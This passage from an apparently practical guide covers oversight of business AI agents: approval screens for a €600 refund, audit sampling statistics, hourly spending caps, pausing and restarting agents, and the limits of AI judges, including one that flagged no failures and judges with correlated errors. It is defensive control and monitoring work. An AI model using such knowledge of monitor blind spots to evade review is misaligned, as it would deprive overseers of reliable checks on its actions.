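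If we leave out workflows in which the researchers found no outside action, people approve something in about 4 percent of the rest. That is low, but many of these actions are probably harmless, such as saving a summary to a spreadsheet. The workflows are public templates, often made as examples, and a company may add an approval step when it adapts one. The figures mainly show that someone who builds a refund agent from a template shouldn't expect it to include an approval step.

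### When nobody answers

An approval step also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The software can wait, refuse, proceed or pass the request to someone else.

| If nobody answers | Main drawback | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | The request may sit for weeks | New suppliers, changed bank details and NDAs, with a reminder |
| Refuse | Someone may lose money because the company was slow | Optional purchases that an employee can request again |
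| Proceed | The approval step becomes a mere delay | Cheap, reversible actions where waiting costs more than a likely mistake |
| Pass to another person | It uses a second person's time, and that person may not answer either | Refunds and urgent orders |

A company can choose between waiting for review and proceeding by comparing the cost of delay with the expected loss from a mistake. If a €600 refund has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the money could not be recovered, paying it without review loses €30 on average. If another day's wait costs €2 in extra messages from the customer, it is better to wait. A €100 order of dish soap with the same chance of error might lose a fifth of its value if it is wrong, which makes the expected loss €1. If the shop would otherwise run out and lose €18 in profit a day, the order should go ahead.

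If the company is content for the agent to proceed whenever nobody answers, it probably doesn't need approval for those cases. Proceeding without an answer also invites abuse, because a fraudster who learns that unanswered refund requests go through after 24 hours can submit claims on Friday evening.

Tang and colleagues describe a workflow for publishing content that has separate branches for approval, rejection and no answer, and sends unanswered requests to a manager. Anthropic says that when its coding agent runs with no user to ask, the software ends the process once the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Ending the process is reasonable for a programming task that someone can restart, but a customer's claim has to stay open.

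Whatever the rule for unanswered requests, the log should record "no answer" as a separate outcome. If it records these requests as approved, the company will later believe that a person checked them.

### An approval screen for a €600 refund

A customer claims that a €600 coffee machine arrived with a dented side and wants the money back. The sum is above the agent's €200 limit, so the case goes to a clerk, who might see this:

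| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for review | Above the €200 limit; no record shows when the damage occurred |
| Customer's request | Full refund of €600, with the original message and photograph |
| Order record | Delivered 6 October, claim made 9 October; nothing refunded so far; no card dispute |
| Carrier's record | Delivered; no damage reported |
| Earlier claims | One in three years, for €40 |
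| Policy | The clause on damaged items, with its version number |
| Not yet known | Whether the box was damaged; nobody has inspected the machine |
| Question for the clerk | Did the damage probably happen before delivery? Yes, no or can't tell |
| Agent's proposal, shown after the clerk answers | Refund €600 to the original card once the carrier has collected the machine |
| Choices | Approve, change the amount or conditions, refuse, ask for more information |
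| Expiry | End of the next working day, or earlier if the order, refund total, card dispute or policy changes |
| If nobody answers | To the supervisor after four working hours; no payment |

The records come straight from the shop's systems, and the clerk can open each one. The screen includes a "not yet known" line because tidy records can make a case look more certain than it is. In this case, the line should prompt the clerk to ask for a photograph of the box before deciding.

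The four choices have buttons of the same size. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some existing systems let the reviewer edit an action or add comments as well as approve or reject it. Without an edit option, a clerk who thinks €300 is fair has to either approve a €600 refund or refund nothing. If the clerk changes the amount, the approval covers only the new amount. The approve button should state the effect in neutral wording, such as "Refund €600 to card ending 4417". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise describes each action to the user without recommending approval.

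After the clerk approves, the screen shows "approved, not yet paid" until the carrier has collected the machine and the payment system confirms the refund. If the refund still hasn't been paid an hour after the machine is back, an employee gets an alert, because someone may already have told the customer that the money is on its way.

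## Checking after the act, and changing the agent's authority

An approval step delays every case that goes through it, and reviewers may still miss most of the errors. The alternative is to let the agent act and have reviewers check some of its decisions afterwards. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Singaporean guidance described earlier, accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Figures without a named source are illustrations.

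### When a later check is enough

A later check can replace approval if each error is small, the company can recover from it and the records show it. A wrong €40 refund for a parcel reported missing usually meets all three conditions, because the company can absorb the loss even if it never gets the money back, and the carrier's delivery scan shows the mistake. A €20,000 payment to a fraudster's account is large and hard to get back. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy for agents and has a similar rule for the middle one. The agent may act without approval only if someone can reverse the action or the company has a way to limit the damage.

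The third condition is the easiest to overlook. If no record shows when a lamp cracked, a checker reviewing the case a week later knows no more than the agent did. Some errors also don't show up in single cases. A checker could find every sampled stock order reasonable and still miss agent bullwhip, the swings in orders that agents can cause even when demand is steady.

### How many cases to check

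Suppose a checker examines 300 random refunds and finds no errors. If the agent were wrong in 1 percent of cases, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same limit.

| Random cases checked, no errors found | True rate is probably below, if the checker recognises every error | The same, if the checker recognises 70 percent |
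|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

Random audits find frequent errors much sooner than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. A small sample will therefore expose an agent that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong once in 200 cases.

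The last column matters because careful checkers miss things. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately read the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and eight of these were the same. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a genuine defect.

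Proving that errors are very rare can cost more than the errors. At €3 a check, 3,000 checks cost €9,000. A shop that pays 1,000 refunds a month, at €40 each, would lose about €400 a month if 1 percent were wrong, so it has little reason to find out whether the true rate is 0.1 percent. A company may also have too few contracts to check. If its agent clears 790 confidentiality agreements a year, it would need almost four years to collect 3,000, and by then the model and the playbook would have changed.

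Software should pick the decisions to review at random, after the agent has made them. A clerk who checks the first ten refunds each morning will miss anything that goes wrong only at night.

### Extra checks where errors are likely

A random sample of 300 may include two refunds close to the authority limit and none for a product that went on sale last week. The company can check extra cases in such groups, and it should do the same for refusals. But it can't simply add the results together:

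| Group | Refunds in the month | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the limit, or a new product | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| All others | 9,500 | 200 | 1 | 48 |

The checker found 11 errors in 300 cases. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate of 98 wrong refunds out of 10,000, or about 1 percent. The unweighted rate is 3.7 percent because the first group makes up a third of the checks but only a twentieth of the refunds. That rate would rise every time the company checked more risky cases, even if the agent hadn't changed.

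Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. The one error found among the ordinary refunds stands for about 48 errors, so a second would have raised the estimated overall error rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this effect on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, which they grouped by the model's reported confidence. With 200 checks, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and by 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The extra checks should therefore be added to a decent random sample rather than taken from it.

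Pinterest has used weighted samples every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Content with a high risk score is more likely to be sampled, and the weights correct for this (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to infer an agent's error rate from complaints.

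*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically adjusts the number of extra checks. An expert checks every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest, say 5 percent. An error found in that 5 percent raises the threshold, and it counts as 20 errors because it represents others that nobody checked. Errors found below the threshold lower it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that go unchecked settles near the company's target, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated.

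The method assumes that the expert is always right, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 50 errors a year and 5 percent spot checks, the share of errors that escape could be more than 40 percentage points off target and still be within the guarantee, which is too loose to be useful to a refund team.

### Errors repeated at speed

A monthly sample is too slow when an agent repeats the same mistake hundreds of times an hour. Suppose that after a policy update the agent starts refunding parcels that did arrive, and pays 600 wrong refunds an hour, each for €40. That costs €24,000 an hour, or €192,000 in an eight-hour night. An authority limit of €200 per refund wouldn't block any of them. A total cap of €5,000 an hour would stop them after 12.5 minutes, or 125 wrong refunds. Correct refunds also count towards the cap, so the agent would stop a little sooner.

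The cap should cover any 60-minute period. If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can pay out €5,000 just before ten o'clock and another €5,000 just after. The agent also should not resume by itself once the hour is over, because it could then lose up to €5,000 every hour, or €120,000 a day.

A tight cap limits losses but also limits what the agent can do. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated five customer-service requests and counted wrong refusals as losses too. The average loss was $302 with no restrictions, $287 with a fixed cap and $13 with a tight overall budget, but that budget released only a fifth of the agent's possible authority. Five invented requests are not enough evidence for setting a shop's cap, so the shop's own busiest normal hour is a better starting point. If the total for that hour is €3,500, a cap of €5,000 leaves some room for a surge.

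Slow errors stay below such a cap. Thirty wrong €40 refunds an hour add only €1,200, which never triggers the cap but costs €28,800 a day. Reviewers have to catch these errors by checking random samples. Wrong refusals don't trigger a spending cap either, because the agent pays nothing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer systems, also limits the number of tool calls and changes in a period. A shop could likewise stop the agent if refusals in an hour reach twice their usual number.

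### Stopping, restarting and repairing

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving people the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and undo actions that are waiting to take effect. As with spending limits, the payment system should enforce a stop by rejecting the agent's requests.

Any employee who notices a problem should be able to pause the agent, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. A manager with 400 customers waiting has a reason to restart too early, so somebody outside that team should agree to the restart. They should first see the agent rerun the failed cases correctly, and then restart it with a much lower cap, perhaps €1,000 an hour for the first day.

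Stopping an agent also causes problems, because its work still has to be done. Employees need a way to decide urgent refunds, and the shop needs another way to order stock, such as the base-stock formula, so that it doesn't run out of soap while someone looks for the fault.

After the agent has stopped, the company still has to correct the decisions the agent has already carried out. A sample isn't enough for this, so in the parcel example, someone should search for every refund since the policy update where the carrier recorded a delivery. Chasing 125 customers for €40 each would probably cost more than it recovers, but the company should at least make sure those refunds don't count against the customers as suspicious claims.

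When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the company should pay the customer without waiting for an appeal. One wrong refusal in a random sample of 300 decisions from 9,000 suggests that about 30 customers are owed money, so the checker should look for the cause and then for everyone it affected. The company can cancel wrong orders that haven't shipped, and ask the other side to amend a contract that the agent shouldn't have cleared.

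### AI judges as later checkers

PolicyGuard used a second model to block bad actions before they happened. A company can also have a second model, often called an AI judge, read every completed case, even when there are too many for a team of people to read. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labeling content with a language model cost over 90 percent less than human review, at similar quality.

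Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refund decisions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct decisions will flag 179 cases, made up of 80 errors and 99 correct decisions. People who checked 179 random decisions instead would find about two errors, so the judge is very useful for finding cases to repair.

It is a poor measure of the error rate, because it flagged 1.8 percent of cases when 1 percent were wrong. The rarer the errors, the worse this gets. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1 percent of items break the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction, which in the terms used for refunds is:

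true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the 10,000 refunds, this is (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 1 percent. But people have to check cases by hand to measure the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and that may take more work than measuring the agent's error rate directly. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model and a judge on text questions. Under favourable assumptions, the judge saved human checks in only six, and in none of the pairings tested on questions with images. Many judges looked accurate because they accepted most answers, but were not good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

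An automatic judge that flags nothing provides no evidence that the agent is working well, and the formula can't correct a result of zero. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the company behind the food-ordering agent, studied the automatic judge meant to catch its failures. In 100 test conversations, the judge flagged no failures, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

The judge had often recorded the problem. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The scores didn't affect whether a conversation passed, because the software that decided this reacted only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The conversations were generated, and other companies' checks may work much better. Any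 company can test its own checks by planting a wrong refund among completed cases and seeing whether an alert reaches a person.

The judge may also miss the same errors as the agent. Mohammadi had one small model act as the refund agent and then check its own work step by step. It flagged only six of 13 runs with faults that arose naturally, compared with 44 of 50 runs in which Mohammadi made the agent stop early. All seven runs that it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The natural faults differed from the planted ones, so a shared weakness is only one possible explanation. In another test, running the same judge three times and taking the majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain.

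A judge from another developer may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found about as much overlap in errors between leading models from different developers as between three Gemini models. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

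Adding smaller open models raised that figure, although the larger group's majority vote was slightly less accurate. These tests used general preference questions, so the overlap on refunds could be larger or smaller. If there is a carrier's scan, a warehouse count or a bank record, the company should compare it with the agent's decision before asking another model, because these records don't depend on how any model reads the policy.

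### The records an auditor needs

To check a decision months later, an auditor must be able to reconstruct what information the agent had at the time and what it did. The systems that carry out each step should write a log, and the agent should not have permission to change it.

| Record | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Original request, attachments and later messages | Whether the agent understood the case |
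| Data the agent looked up, as they stood then | Whether it had the right facts |
| Versions of the model, instructions, policy and tools | Which other cases the same fault may affect |
| Every step, including failed ones | Whether the agent skipped a check |
| Decision, policy clause and reported confidence | Whether the decision follows from the policy |
| Any approval, with what the reviewer saw | Whether a person decided, or nobody answered |
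| Authority limit and running total at that moment | Whether the limits worked |
| Confirmation from the payment, ordering or signing system | Whether the action happened, and only once |
| Appeals, returns, card disputes and corrections | How the case turned out |
| Chance that the case had of entering the sample | How much weight it gets in the error rate |

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses such logs to find the stage at which an answer went wrong. If the agent never found the relevant rule, the search needs fixing. If it had the rule and still decided wrongly, the case becomes an example for improving its decisions. The logs supply cases for human review and later tests, but they don't automatically change the live rules. Many records contain personal data, so the company has to decide when to delete them.

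### Widening the agent's authority

A new agent has no track record, so a company can start by logging its decisions without carrying them out, then widen its authority as evidence accumulates. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar stages, applied to each skill separately. An agent moves up a stage only when its results are good enough and a person approves, but it moves down automatically when quality drops.

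They leave the thresholds open. For missing-parcel claims, a company might use these:

| Stage | Who decides | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded only | Employees; the agent's decisions have no effect | At most 4 wrong in 200 random cases, which supports a rate below 5% |
| 2. Approval of every case | The agent proposes, a person agrees | At most 4 wrong in 500, which supports a rate below 2%; reviewers catch at least 14 of 20 planted errors |
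| 3. Approval above a limit | The agent alone up to the break-even amount | At most 4 wrong in 1,000 below the limit, which supports a rate below 1%; no breach of the total cap |
| 4. Sampling | The agent, within its authority limit and total cap | A person reviews 300 random cases a month |

An independent checker should count the agent's errors. Weber and Taneja use the share of outputs that reviewers correct, but they warn that a low share may only mean the reviewers are inattentive. Their rule also requires the share to be lower than it was three periods earlier. Taken literally, this would keep an agent with a steady 0.5 percent error rate from gaining authority, so a fixed ceiling seems better.

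Even at the last stage, people should keep deciding some cases themselves to maintain their skills, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. A clerk who hasn't decided a refund for a year will probably be worse at spotting a wrong one.

### Narrowing it, and starting again

At stage 4, the company could return to requiring approval above a limit if a monthly sample of 300 contains seven or more errors. An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time would reach seven by chance in about 3 percent of months, while one that is wrong 4 percent of the time would reach it in about 95 percent. Returning to approval for a while adds some wages and delay, so an occasional false alarm is acceptable. The company should also return to approval after a single wrong payment above €500 or a breach of the total cap, without waiting for the sample.

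The company can narrow the agent's authority over some types of case and not others. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that groups requests by issue. If one group's results get worse, automation stops for that group only, and employees handle those cases with suggestions from the model until the developers have retrained and recalibrated it.

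Some changes make an agent's past record irrelevant even if nothing has gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that current evidence has to justify an agent's authority at all times. An error rate measured with last year's model doesn't meet that standard. The affected cases should go back to stage 1 whenever the agent gets a new model, rewritten instructions or access to a new tool, and whenever a policy changes or the business adds a product line.

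Stage 1 can be quick the second time, because the company has stored cases to test on. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses problems in product recommendations, whose engineers re-test their prompts against past results before they upgrade a model. A refund team can run the old and new models on the same 500 past claims without paying any refunds. If 25 decisions change, a person can tell which model does better on these claims by reading only those 25. This check won't reveal errors that both models make. If the only change is a new rule for opened boxes, the agent can keep its authority over claims for missing parcels.
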